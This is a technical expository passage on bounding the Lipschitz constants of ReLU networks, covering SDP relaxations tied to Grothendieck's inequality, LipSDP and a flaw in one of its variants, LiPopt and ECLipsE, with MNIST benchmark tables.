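The times are only roughly comparable because the programs, computers and training data differed, but the size of the input region seems to affect them at least as much as the number of units does. Splittgerber tested the effect of region size on a network with two hidden layers of 24 MaxMin units. With every input between −0.1 and 0.1, the calculation took 5.1 seconds and gave a local constant of 3.32. Over all inputs, it took about six minutes and gave a global constant of 4.23.

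A smaller region contains fewer activation patterns. Kuang and colleagues point out that local constants can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time once the radius is small enough. The hardness results rule out a comparable method for the global constant in general.

For the network with 44 hidden units, Splittgerber found that L was exactly 10,802. The most precise variant of LipSDP, which is supposed to give upper bounds, had returned 5,895, so its bound was invalid.

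## How can it be bounded within a known factor for one hidden layer?

Exact methods become impractical at a few dozen hidden units, but for networks with one hidden layer, a much faster method by Wang and colleagues computes an upper bound on the FGL constant in polynomial time. The bound is at most 1.78 times the constant for ℓ∞ changes and 1.26 times for ℓ2 changes, however many inputs and hidden units the network has. A certified radius computed from it is therefore at least 56% of the radius the FGL constant would give for ℓ∞ changes and 79% for ℓ2 changes. The guarantee does not limit how far the bound can be above L.

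### From activation patterns to unit vectors

For a two-layer ReLU network, the ℓ∞-FGL is the maximum of ‖Ay‖₁ over all vectors y of zeros and ones, where A has one row per input and one column per hidden unit. Wang and colleagues turn this search into a semidefinite program in four steps:

1. Write the norm with signs. The absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative. So ‖v‖₁ is the largest value of s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + ⋯ when each sᵢ is 1 or −1, and the FGL constant is the maximum of sᵀAy over all choices of s and y.
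2. Turn zeros and ones into signs. Let yⱼ = (tⱼ + 1)/2, so that tⱼ is 1 when unit j is on and −1 when it is off. The quantity to maximise becomes ½ sᵀA(t + e), where e is a vector of ones.
3. Add one extra sign, τ. The terms that come from t are products of two signs, but those that come from e contain only one. Replacing e with τe gives ½ sᵀA(t + τe), in which every term is a product of two signs. The maximum stays the same, because if the best solution has τ = −1, reversing all the signs gives an equally good one with τ = 1. Unit j now counts as on when tⱼ equals τ.
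4. Replace each sign with a unit vector, and each product of two signs with the inner product of the two vectors.

The first three steps are exact. The fourth is a relaxation, and the new problem is to maximise

½ Σ Aᵢⱼ ⟨sᵢ, tⱼ + τ⟩, summed over all inputs i and hidden units j,

where every sᵢ, every tⱼ and τ is a unit vector, in as many dimensions as needed. A sign is a unit vector in one dimension, so every choice of signs is still allowed and the maximum cannot fall below the FGL constant.

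The relaxed problem is easier because it depends only on the inner products of the vectors. With m inputs and n hidden units, these fill a symmetric matrix X with n + m + 1 rows. Its diagonal entries are all 1, because the vectors have length 1, and it has no negative eigenvalues. Any symmetric matrix with these two properties contains the inner products of some set of unit vectors. The objective is a weighted sum of the entries of X, so the problem is an SDP. The original problem, which uses signs instead of vectors, also requires X to have rank 1. That condition makes it hard, and the SDP drops it. For a network with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units, X has 1,041 rows, while the original search covers 2²⁵⁶ activation patterns.

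Solvers maximise the SDP's objective only approximately, so the value they return can be slightly below the true maximum. The SDP's dual is a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Every point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid upper bound, so a certificate should be based on a dual solution.

The method also works for other activation functions. If the slopes lie between a and b, step 2 uses yⱼ = ((b − a)tⱼ + a + b)/2. Once τ is included, every term is still a product of two signs, so the same guarantee applies.

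### An example with two inputs

The network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

is small enough to solve by hand. The columns of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Either unit alone gives a gradient with ℓ1 norm 2, and both together give (2, 0), which also has norm 2. The ℓ∞-FGL is therefore 2. The rows of the hidden weight matrix are linearly independent, so L is 2 as well. The product bound is 4, because an ℓ∞ change of size 1 can move each unit's input by 2, and the output adds the two units.

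For this network, the SDP maximises

½ (⟨s₁, t₁ + t₂ + 2τ⟩ + ⟨s₂, t₁ − t₂⟩).

The best s₁ and s₂ point in the same direction as the vectors they multiply, which turns each inner product into a length. The best τ points in the same direction as t₁ + t₂. What remains is

1 + ½ (‖t₁ + t₂‖ + ‖t₁ − t₂‖).

If t₁ and t₂ are signs, one of these lengths is 2 and the other is 0, so the result is 2. If they are unit vectors, the result is largest when they are at right angles, because the squares of the two lengths always add up to 4. Both lengths are then √2, and the result is 1 + √2, or about 2.414. The SDP bound is therefore 21% above the FGL constant, while the product bound is 100% above it.

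The overestimate grows if each unit is paired with another that has the opposite input weights. The network then computes |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, and its FGL constant is still 2. The columns of A now add up to zero, so τ has no effect, and the SDP gives 2√2, or about 2.83, which is 41% too high. This ratio of √2 is the largest possible when all the vectors lie in a plane, by a theorem of Jean-Louis Krivine described in Gilles Pisier's survey *Grothendieck's Theorem, past and present* (2011).

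### Why the overestimate has a limit

Grothendieck's inequality, which Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s, limits how much unit vectors can gain over signs. For any matrix M, let OPT be the largest value of Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ when every xᵢ and yⱼ is a sign, and let SDP be the largest value when they are unit vectors and inner products replace the products. Then

OPT ≤ SDP ≤ K_G × OPT,

where K_G, Grothendieck's constant, is a single number that works for matrices of every size. To apply this to a network, let M be the matrix A with one extra column, the sum of all its columns, which corresponds to τ. The FGL constant is half of OPT and the bound is half of SDP, so the bound is at most K_G times the FGL constant.

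As Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, explain, each upper bound on K_G comes from a rounding algorithm, which converts the unit vectors back into signs while keeping a guaranteed share of the SDP value. The simplest algorithm picks a random hyperplane through the origin and gives each vector the sign 1 or −1 according to the side it falls on. The hyperplane separates two vectors with a probability proportional to the angle between them. If their inner product is r, the product of their signs is therefore, on average,

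(2/π) arcsin r.

In the first example, the rounded objective averages exactly 2. No choice of signs can exceed 2, so almost every hyperplane gives an optimal activation pattern. Rounding turns unit j on if tⱼ and τ land on the same side of the hyperplane. In general, the resulting pattern may not be optimal, but its gradient norm is a lower bound on the FGL constant, which complements the SDP's upper bound for the same network.

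Hyperplane rounding shrinks some terms of the sum more than others because arcsin is nonlinear. When the terms have different signs, the total can shrink by more than any single term does. Krivine avoided this by replacing the vectors, before rounding, with new ones whose inner products are sin(cr), where c is a fixed number. Rounding then gives an average of (2/π) × cr, so every term, and therefore the whole sum, shrinks by the same factor, 2c/π.

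The number c should be as large as possible, but the new vectors must still have length 1. The Taylor series of sin(cr) shows how large c can be. Each power of r is the inner product of two longer vectors, built by multiplying together the coordinates of the original ones, and the negative terms can be handled by reversing signs in one of the two groups of vectors. The squared lengths then add up to

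c + c³/3! + c⁵/5! + ⋯ = sinh c,

which equals 1 when c = ln(1 + √2), or about 0.881. Rounding therefore keeps 56.1% of the SDP value on average. At least one choice of signs does as well as the average, so SDP is at most π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.7822 times OPT.

### Newer bounds on Grothendieck's constant

Wang and colleagues used the bound K_G < 1.783, which is Krivine's 1977 bound rounded up. Krivine conjectured that his bound was the exact value of K_G. Mark Braverman and co-workers disproved this in *The Grothendieck constant is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound* (2011) but chose not to give an explicit new bound.

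The known range for K_G narrowed quickly in 2026. *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (Heilman, 2026) gave an early explicit improvement, on the order of 0.00001, by projecting the vectors onto a random plane and choosing signs with a degree-five polynomial. In August, *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved, with help from an AI research system, that K_G lies between 1.7135 and 1.7818. Its first decimal place had been unknown until then. In October, *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) narrowed the range to 1.773–1.7799, and *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 2026) then lowered the upper end slightly, to 1.77987164. Both October proofs depend on extensive computer calculations.

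These improvements make almost no difference to certification. Replacing Krivine's bound with Peng's raises the guaranteed share of the certified radius from 56.1% to 56.2%.

The lower bound of 1.773 means that for some matrices the SDP value exceeds OPT by a factor of at least 1.77. Adding a mirror image of every column to such a matrix, as in the second example, produces a two-layer network whose SDP bound is too high by the same factor. A better analysis of this SDP therefore cannot lower the guarantee below 1.77, and the hardness results for the ℓ∞-FGL suggest that other polynomial-time algorithms cannot do better.

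### The version for ℓ2 changes

The ℓ2 version needs no signs for the inputs, because the square of the Euclidean norm already consists of products. With the same substitution for y, the squared FGL constant is the maximum of

¼ ‖A(t + τe)‖₂²,

where τ and the entries of t are signs. Expanding the square gives products of two signs, which the SDP again replaces with inner products of unit vectors. The matrix X now has only n + 1 rows, regardless of the number of inputs. The square root of the SDP's maximum is the upper bound.

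In the first example, the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles and have squared length 2. The objective is therefore

¼ (2‖t₁ + τ‖² + 2‖t₂ + τ‖²).

Two unit vectors add up to a vector of length at most 2, so the objective is at most 4, and setting all three signs equal attains this value. The SDP bound is therefore √4 = 2. The ℓ2-FGL is also 2, attained with both units on, so the SDP bound is exact here, as is the product bound, √2 × √2 = 2.

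The little Grothendieck inequality limits the overestimate when the coefficients form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, as those of a squared length do. For such matrices, hyperplane rounding works without Krivine's preparation. The Taylor series of arcsin r, which is r + r³/6 + ⋯, has only positive coefficients, so for these matrices the higher powers of r never add a negative total to the objective. The rounded value is therefore, on average, at least 2/π times the SDP value.

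This limits the overestimate to a factor of π/2 for the squared constant and √(π/2), or about 1.253, for the constant itself. Unlike K_G, the factor π/2 is known exactly, and Heilman and colleagues credit Grothendieck with proving the bound. For two-layer networks, the SDP gives the same value as LipSDP, which is its dual.

### The equivalent program from 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues had already used an equivalent SDP for ℓ∞ changes in 2018. Wang and colleagues show that the two programs differ only in how they count and scale the products of two signs. The earlier program counts each product twice and divides the total by four, while the later one counts it once and divides by two.

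The 2018 program therefore gave the same numbers, and its certificates were just as valid. But Raghunathan and colleagues treated the relaxation as a heuristic for a hard quadratic problem, so users had no guarantee on how far the bound might exceed the FGL constant. The 2022 analysis provided that guarantee by linking the program to Grothendieck's inequality. It also showed that a different norm requires a different inequality, which led to the ℓ2 version and its smaller factor.

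### Results on digit classifiers

Wang and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called GeoLIP and tested it on two-layer networks with 8 to 256 hidden ReLU units. They trained the networks on MNIST for 10 epochs, and every network classified more than 92% of the test images correctly. The values below are for the score of the digit 8.

The comparison includes LiPopt-2, the version of Latorre and colleagues' polynomial method that was fast enough to run. The sampled value is the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, so it is a lower bound.

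For ℓ∞ changes, the results were:

| Hidden units | SDP | LiPopt-2 | Product bound | Sampled | Exact FGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142.19 | 180.38 | 411.90 | 134.76 | 134.76 |
| 16 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 | 175.24 | 175.24 |
| 64 | 287.60 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 | 253.89 | not computed |
| 128 | 346.27 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 | 266.22 | not computed |
| 256 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 | 306.98 | not computed |

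For the two smallest networks, the SDP bound is about 6% above the exact FGL constant, compared with a worst case of 78%. At 256 units, the SDP bound is 425.04 and sampling gives a lower bound of 306.98, so the SDP bound is at most about 38% above the constant. Without sampling, the worst-case guarantee implies only that the constant is at least 425.04/1.78, or about 239.

The other two upper bounds get looser relative to the SDP bound as the networks grow. LiPopt-2 is 1.27 times the SDP bound at 8 units and 2.38 times at 256. The FGL constant cannot exceed the SDP bound, so for the largest network LiPopt-2 overestimates the FGL constant by a factor of at least 2.38, and the product bound overestimates it by a factor of at least 6.3. Each row describes one trained network and one output, so the ratios could differ for other networks.

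For the network with 256 units, the SDP bound guarantees that no ℓ∞ change smaller than 30/425.04, or about 0.071, can lower the score for the digit 8 by 30. LiPopt-2 guarantees this only up to 0.030, and the product bound only up to 0.011. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 brightness levels, these limits are about 18, 8 and 3 levels. An exact value of L could not raise the limit above 30/306.98, or about 0.098, because L is at least the sampled value, 306.98.

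These limits apply to one score. Certifying a prediction requires the constants of score differences, which the same SDP can bound.

The table below gives the average time per class in seconds.

| Hidden units | SDP for ℓ∞ | LiPopt-2 for ℓ∞ | SDP for ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.5 | 1,533 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 22.3 | 1,572 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 31.7 | 1,831 | 1.3 |
| 128 | 42.2 | 2,055 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 70.9 | 2,690 | 4.1 |

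At 256 units, the SDP was about 38 times faster than LiPopt-2, though some of this difference may come from the methods' different solvers. The next, more precise version, LiPopt-3, would have needed at least 200 hours to compute a single constant for the network with 8 units. Solving the dual of the ℓ∞ SDP instead gave identical bounds but took 976 seconds at 256 units. If each of the 45 score differences takes as long as a single score, bounding all of them for the largest network takes about 53 minutes with the original SDP and 34 hours with LiPopt-2. These bounds have to be computed only once per network.

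For ℓ2 changes, the bounds were much closer together:

| Hidden units | SDP | Product bound | Sampled | Exact FGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.531 | 11.035 | 6.527 | 6.527 |
| 16 | 8.801 | 13.936 | 8.795 | 8.799 |
| 64 | 12.573 | 22.501 | 11.901 | not computed |
| 128 | 15.205 | 30.972 | 13.030 | not computed |
| 256 | 18.590 | 35.716 | 14.610 | not computed |

Where the exact constant is available, the SDP bound is less than 0.1% above it. The product bound is also tighter for ℓ2 changes than for ℓ∞ changes: at 256 units, it is 2.4 times the sampled value for ℓ2 and 8.8 times for ℓ∞. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why training with product bounds has worked for ℓ2 changes but not for ℓ∞.

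The guarantee also shows that the sampled value at 256 units is too low. The SDP bound is 1.27 times the sampled value, but it can be at most 1.253 times the FGL constant. The FGL constant must therefore be at least 18.590/1.2533, or about 14.83, which is above the sampled 14.610. L almost certainly equals the FGL constant for this network, so the 200,000 random inputs missed the steepest part of the function.

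Multiplying the ℓ2 bounds by √784 = 28 gives quick bounds for ℓ∞ changes. If both sets of results come from the same networks, the converted bounds are between 22% and 33% above the ℓ∞ SDP bounds across the five networks, although Wang and colleagues consider the conversion too loose to be useful. At 256 units, the converted bound is 18.590 × 28, or about 521, which is 22% above the ℓ∞ SDP bound and about half the LiPopt-2 bound. It takes 4.1 seconds to compute. The conversion works well here because the gradients are spread over many pixels.

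## How are deeper networks bounded?

The guaranteed factors for the two-layer SDP rely on the network having only one hidden layer, so that each term of the formal gradient contains a single unknown slope. A second hidden layer multiplies every term by another unknown slope, and Grothendieck's inequality no longer applies. Several methods still give valid upper bounds on the FGL constant of a deeper network. The simplest uses only the norm of each weight matrix, and others also use the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative.

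### The product bound and rescaling

The product bound can be computed for a network of any depth, but its value depends on which weights represent the function. In the earlier example, rewriting |x| as 0.1·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x) raised the product from 2 to 10.1.

This rewriting is possible in every ReLU network, because ReLU(αv) = α·ReLU(v) for any positive α. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

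The same freedom can also lower the bound. For a network with three weight matrices, we can search for the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ of positive scale factors that minimise

‖W³D₂⁻¹‖ × ‖D₂W²D₁⁻¹‖ × ‖D₁W¹‖.

The minimum is also a valid bound for tanh and sigmoid networks, even though rescaling would change the functions these networks compute. The formal gradient contains the slopes as diagonal matrices, and diagonal matrices commute, so each scale factor cancels with its inverse.

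Kuang and colleagues tested this on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units and at least 97% test accuracy. The product of spectral norms gave a bound of 26.78, which a standard optimiser lowered to 21.94 in 31 seconds. They also ran the method from Xu and Sivaranjani's *ECLipsE* (2024), which solves a small SDP for each layer, and obtained 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds.

Rescaling therefore achieved 54% of the SDP method's improvement in about a ninth of the time. This comparison involves only one network. Kuang and colleagues also timed their own implementation of ECLipsE, which used a general-purpose solver, so other code could be faster. They also say that the difference almost disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser (one that adjusts the step size for each weight).

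For ℓ∞ changes and a single output, we can find the best rescaling without a search. We replace every weight with its absolute value, drop the biases, and feed a vector of ones through the network. The output is the smallest product bound that any rescaling can give. This works because we can use each unit's value in this calculation as its scale factor, which makes the absolute weights entering every hidden unit add up to 1. For the earlier network 2·ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(−2x₁ + 4x₂), the hidden units receive 4 and 6, so the bound is 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 14. The plain product is 18 and the ℓ∞-FGL is 8.

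Rescaling cannot remove all the looseness. For |x|, no choice of scale factors gives an ℓ2 product below 2, although the FGL constant is 1.

### Using the fact that slopes are never negative

The product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU never magnifies a change, so it would be just as valid if the ReLU's slope could be anywhere between −1 and 1. Kuang and colleagues show how this loosens the bound, using a function of the form σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ is larger than λ and both are positive. The function's slope could reach μ + λ if σ could have negative slopes, but it is at most μ when σ's slopes lie between 0 and 1.

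With μ = 3 and λ = 2, the function is ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). The best rescaled product is 5, and the FGL constant is 3. (The true constant is 1, because both units switch on at zero and the function equals ReLU(x).)

A cheap way to use this information is the loop transformation, which splits each activation function into a straight line and a remainder. For ReLU, the split is

ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2.

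The remainder |v|/2 has slopes of only −1/2 and 1/2. For a two-layer network with hidden weights W and output weights u, bounding the two parts separately gives

L ≤ ½‖uW‖ + ½‖u‖ × ‖W‖.

This bound is never larger than the product bound, because ‖uW‖ is at most ‖u‖ × ‖W‖. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the linear parts cancel, so uW is 0 and the bound is half of 2, or 1, which equals L. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the loop transformation as an intermediate step between the product bound and LipSDP, which is tighter but takes much longer to compute on large networks.

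### The slope inequality

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and co-authors published in 2019, turns the limits on each unit's slope into a quadratic inequality. Take two inputs to the network. Suppose that the value entering some unit differs by Δv between them, and that the unit's output differs by Δz. The average slope Δz/Δv lies between a and b, so Δz − aΔv and Δz − bΔv cannot have the same sign. Therefore

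(Δz − aΔv)(Δz − bΔv) ≤ 0.

For ReLU, where a = 0 and b = 1, this simplifies to

Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

If the value entering a ReLU rises from −1 to 3, then Δv is 4, Δz is 3, and the left-hand side is 3 × 1 = 3. An output change of 5 or −1 would make it negative. The inequality holds exactly when Δz equals Δv multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which is also the assumption about a ReLU used to define the FGL constant.

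The next step combines the inequalities for all units. In a two-layer network, an input change Δx changes the hidden units' inputs by Δv = WΔx and the output by uΔz. Choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit i, and look for a number ζ such that

ζ‖Δx‖² − (uΔz)² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢΔzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ), for all vectors Δx and Δz.

For changes that the network can produce, every term on the right is at least zero, so the left-hand side is too. The output therefore changes by at most √ζ × ‖Δx‖.

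The requirement covers all pairs of vectors, including pairs that no network could produce. This makes it stricter than necessary, so the bound can be higher than the FGL constant, but it also makes the requirement easy to check. Moving everything to one side gives a quadratic expression, which is never negative if and only if its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the multipliers with the smallest ζ is therefore an SDP.

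For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the proof fits on one line. Let the input change by d and the two units' outputs by p and q. With both multipliers equal to 1 and ζ = 1,

d² − (p + q)² = 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q) + (d − p + q)².

The first two terms on the right are at least zero by the slope inequality, and the last is a square. So (p + q)² is at most d², which proves that L is at most 1.

A deeper network needs one such inequality for every unit in every hidden layer. The input change for layer i + 1 is Wⁱ⁺¹Δzⁱ, where Δzⁱ is the change in the outputs of layer i, and the biases cancel. The matrix has one row for each input and hidden unit, and most of its entries are zero because each inequality links only neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues note that building the program one inequality at a time also lets it handle skip connections, in which a layer's output bypasses the layers that follow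 it.

### The variants of LipSDP and an error in one of them

LipSDP has three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has a separate multiplier for every hidden unit, as described above. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for a whole layer, which makes the program smaller but the bound looser when units have unequal scales. For example, both variants give a bound of 1 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the same function is written as 0.1·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x), LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1, because its multipliers can compensate for any rescaling, but LipSDP-Layer gives 5.05.

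The third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds multipliers for all pairs of hidden units in the network and was meant to be the most precise. But *Training Robust Neural Networks Using Lipschitz Bounds*, by Patricia Pauli and co-workers, gives a counterexample in which its result is below the true constant.

The problem is in the inequality for pairs. At a single input, two ReLUs obey a joint slope rule, in which the difference between their outputs is between 0 and 1 times the difference between the values entering them. LipSDP requires the same rule to hold for changes between two inputs, where it can fail. Suppose the value entering one unit rises from 0 to 1, while the value entering another rises from −1 to 0. Both values rise by 1, so the rule requires both outputs to change by the same amount, but the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0.

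This explains how LipSDP-Network could return 5,895 for the network whose constant Splittgerber computed exactly as 10,802. The same problem affects Chordal-LipSDP, a later method by Xue and co-workers that splits the large matrix condition into smaller ones. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, it gives valid bounds only at one setting of its main parameter.

### Why LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of the two-layer SDP

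For two-layer networks, LipSDP-Neuron gives the same value as the ℓ2 relaxation based on unit vectors, although the two look unrelated. Wang and colleagues show why, starting from the largest ratio of |uΔz| to ‖Δx‖ that the slope inequalities allow.

Each output change Δzᵢ equals yᵢΔvᵢ for some slope yᵢ between 0 and 1, so uΔz = Δx·(Ay), where A = Wᵀ diag(u) as before. For fixed slopes, the ratio |uΔz|/‖Δx‖₂ is largest when Δx points along Ay, where it equals ‖Ay‖₂. The maximum of ‖Ay‖₂ over all slopes is the ℓ2-FGL. The slope inequalities therefore give the same problem as the search over activation patterns, and LipSDP relaxes it by adding multipliers.

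A change of variables confirms that the two programs match. With T = diag(λ), LipSDP requires that the matrix

2T − uᵀu − TWWᵀT/ζ

has no negative eigenvalues. The dual of the unit-vector program also minimises a number ζ, which is its bound on the squared constant. It has one multiplier νᵢ per unit, and requires that

diag(ν) − ννᵀ/(4ζ) − AᵀA

has no negative eigenvalues. If no output weight is zero, setting νᵢ = 2ζuᵢ²/λᵢ turns the first condition into the second. (A unit with output weight zero has no effect, so we can delete it.) The two programs have the same optimal value because the unit-vector program satisfies Slater's condition, a standard requirement for a problem and its dual to agree.

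The guarantee for the two-layer relaxation therefore also applies to LipSDP-Neuron, whose bound with one hidden layer is at most 1.253 times the ℓ2-FGL. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the two programs gave identical values on all five networks, but at 256 hidden units LipSDP took 758 seconds and the unit-vector version took 4.1 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also took the result as a hint that LipSDP-Network was wrong, since it was presented as improving on a relaxation whose guarantee is already the best possible in polynomial time, unless P = NP. This is at most suggestive, because the limit concerns the worst case and a valid method could still give smaller values on many networks. The counterexample, however, proves that LipSDP-Network is wrong.

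### Changing the input constraint for ℓ∞

LipSDP measures the input change by its Euclidean length. To bound the ℓ∞ constant, GeoLIP replaces that length with one constraint per input, Δxⱼ² ≤ 1, and gives each its own multiplier τⱼ ≥ 0. The program then looks for the smallest ζ such that

ζ − 2uΔz ≥ Σ τⱼ(1 − Δxⱼ²) + 2 Σ λᵢΔzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ), for all vectors Δx and Δz.

If no coordinate of the input changes by more than 1, the right-hand side is at least zero and the output changes by at most ζ/2. For the earlier example ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the best multipliers give 1 + √2, as the unit vectors did.

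GeoLIP uses the same inequalities for the hidden units as LipSDP, so, like LipSDP, it can handle more hidden layers by adding a group of inequalities for each. For a network with 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 64 units, the matrix has 1,233 rows.

### Polynomial optimisation

LiPopt, the method that Latorre and colleagues published in 2020, works on the formal gradient directly. For a network with weights W, V and u, and therefore two hidden layers, the ℓ∞-FGL is the maximum of

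Σ Wⱼᵢ Vₖⱼ uₖ × sᵢyⱼzₖ, summed over all i, j and k,

where each sᵢ is 1 or −1, and yⱼ and zₖ are the slopes in the first and second hidden layers. Every term contains three unknowns, so this is a polynomial of degree 3. Each further hidden layer raises the degree by one.

To prove that a polynomial p never exceeds K, LiPopt writes K − p as a sum of products of factors that cannot be negative. If y lies between 0 and 1, both y and 1 − y are such factors. For |x|, the polynomial is s(y₁ − y₂). Replacing the sign s with 2t − 1, where t lies between 0 and 1, gives

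1 − (2t − 1)(y₁ − y₂) = t(1 − y₁) + ty₂ + (1 − t)y₁ + (1 − t)(1 − y₂).

No term on the right can be negative, which proves that the FGL constant is at most 1. Finding the best combination of products is a linear program.

LiPopt-k allows products of up to k factors. Two are enough in the example, but with two hidden layers, p contains terms with three unknowns, so no sum of products of two factors can equal K − p. The degree k must therefore be at least the number of layers, and larger values can give tighter bounds.

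The programs grow too quickly for this to work on deep networks. With 784 inputs and 64 units per hidden layer, the polynomial has about 50,000 terms for one hidden layer, 3.2 million for two and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for seven. LiPopt-3 was impractical on fully connected networks, so Wang and colleagues could not use LiPopt as a comparison for networks deeper than two layers.

The polynomial form also shows why a guaranteed approximation factor is hard to obtain for deeper networks. The coefficients WⱼᵢVₖⱼuₖ form a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers. Maximising the sum is essentially a tensor version of the cut norm problem, in which one chooses a set of positions along each of the three dimensions so that the selected entries have the largest total. Grothendieck's inequality gives a fixed approximation factor for matrices. For general tensors, Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it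 was an open problem whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves a fixed factor.

That does not rule out such an algorithm for neural networks, because their tensors have a special structure. For a fixed unit j in the first hidden layer, each coefficient is the product of a number that depends only on i and a number that depends only on k. Wang and colleagues had no theory that uses this structure, though they suggest that the slope inequalities use it in practice.

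They also argue that polynomial optimisation is too general a description of the problem, because it includes tasks such as finding a graph's largest independent set, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a fixed factor unless P = NP. Computing the two-layer FGL constant is also a polynomial optimisation problem, but a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that constant within a fixed factor.

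### GeoLIP on networks with up to eight layers

Wang and colleagues ran GeoLIP on MNIST networks with three, seven and eight weight matrices and 64 units in each hidden layer. The values are ℓ∞ bounds for the score of the digit 8, and the times are averages per class.

| Layers | GeoLIP | Product bound | Sampled | GeoLIP time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 529.42 | 9,023.65 | 311.88 | 120.9 |
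| 7 | 5,156.5 | 1.423 × 10⁷ | 1,168.8 | 284.3 |
| 8 | 8,327.2 | 8.237 × 10⁷ | 1,130.6 | 329.5 |

The product bound is 17 times the GeoLIP bound at three layers and about 9,900 times at eight. These products are not rescaled, which might account for a good part of the difference. Applying the best rescaling would require only one pass through each network.

The ratio of GeoLIP's estimate to the sampled value also grows with depth, from 1.7 at three layers to 4.4 at seven and 7.4 at eight. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation has any guarantee for deeper networks that does not depend on the network.

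The three-layer bound guarantees that no ℓ∞ change below 30/529.42, or about 0.057 (about 14 of 256 brightness levels), can lower the score by 30. At eight layers, the guarantee covers changes of just under one level, so it does not apply when any pixel changes by a whole level. Given the sampled value, even an exact calculation of L could not extend the guarantee beyond about seven levels.

### Solving one layer at a time

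LipSDP and GeoLIP solve for all their multipliers in a single optimization problem, which becomes slow when networks are deep or wide. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that for n hidden layers of m units, the computation LipSDP needs grows in proportion to n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth would multiply it by 16.

A common workaround is to split the network into blocks of a few layers, bound each block with LipSDP and multiply the bounds. Multiplying brings back the weakness of the product bound, since it assumes that when one block amplifies a change the most, its output is the change that the next block amplifies most.

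ECLipsE avoids both problems by passing more than a single number from layer to layer. It starts with M₀ = I, the identity matrix, and for each hidden layer i of a ReLU network computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWⁱMᵢ₋₁⁻¹(Wⁱ)ᵀΛᵢ,

where Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding the layer's multipliers. Kuang and colleagues explain each Mᵢ as a way of measuring length. If we measure a change Δz in the outputs of layer i by the square root of ΔzᵀMᵢΔz, it is never longer than the change in the previous layer, measured with Mᵢ₋₁. By the last hidden layer, the change is therefore still no longer than the original input change. The final step works out how much the output weights can stretch a change of that length.

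Splitting the large matrix condition in this way is exact, because it holds if and only if all the smaller conditions hold. ECLipsE can still give a looser bound than LipSDP-Neuron, because it chooses each multiplier Λᵢ by solving an SDP that accounts only for the layers up to i and the next weight matrix, while LipSDP-Neuron optimises all the multipliers together. With one hidden layer, there are no later layers to consider, so the two methods give the same bound.

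A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and ignores the next weight matrix. The multiplier then has a formula,

λᵢ = 2 / ‖WⁱMᵢ₋₁⁻¹(Wⁱ)ᵀ‖,

so the method solves no SDPs at all. Its result is never above the product bound. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), ECLipsE gives 1, ECLipsE-Fast gives √2 and the product bound is 2.

The running time of ECLipsE grows in proportion to nm⁴ and that of ECLipsE-Fast to nm³, where n is the number of layers and m is their width. Doubling the depth therefore only doubles the running time of either method, but ECLipsE remains slow for very wide layers.

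### Tests on deep and wide networks

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on 40 randomly generated networks with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 units per layer, allowing 15 minutes for each calculation. With 80 units per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed to finish at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer failed to finish at 50. CPLip, a method based on Combettes and Pesquet's work, gave the tightest bounds on small networks but returned no bounds beyond 20 layers. Both versions of ECLipsE finished at 100 layers.

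Where LipSDP finished, ECLipsE's bounds were very close to LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's were very close to LipSDP-Layer's. All of these bounds fell further below the product bound as depth increased.

On 100-layer networks with 80 to 160 units per layer, LipSDP could run only when the network was split into blocks. ECLipsE-Fast ran faster and gave tighter bounds than LipSDP-Layer for every split Xu and Sivaranjani tried.

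Width was a greater obstacle than depth. With 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once each layer had 300 units. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds with 1,000 units per layer.

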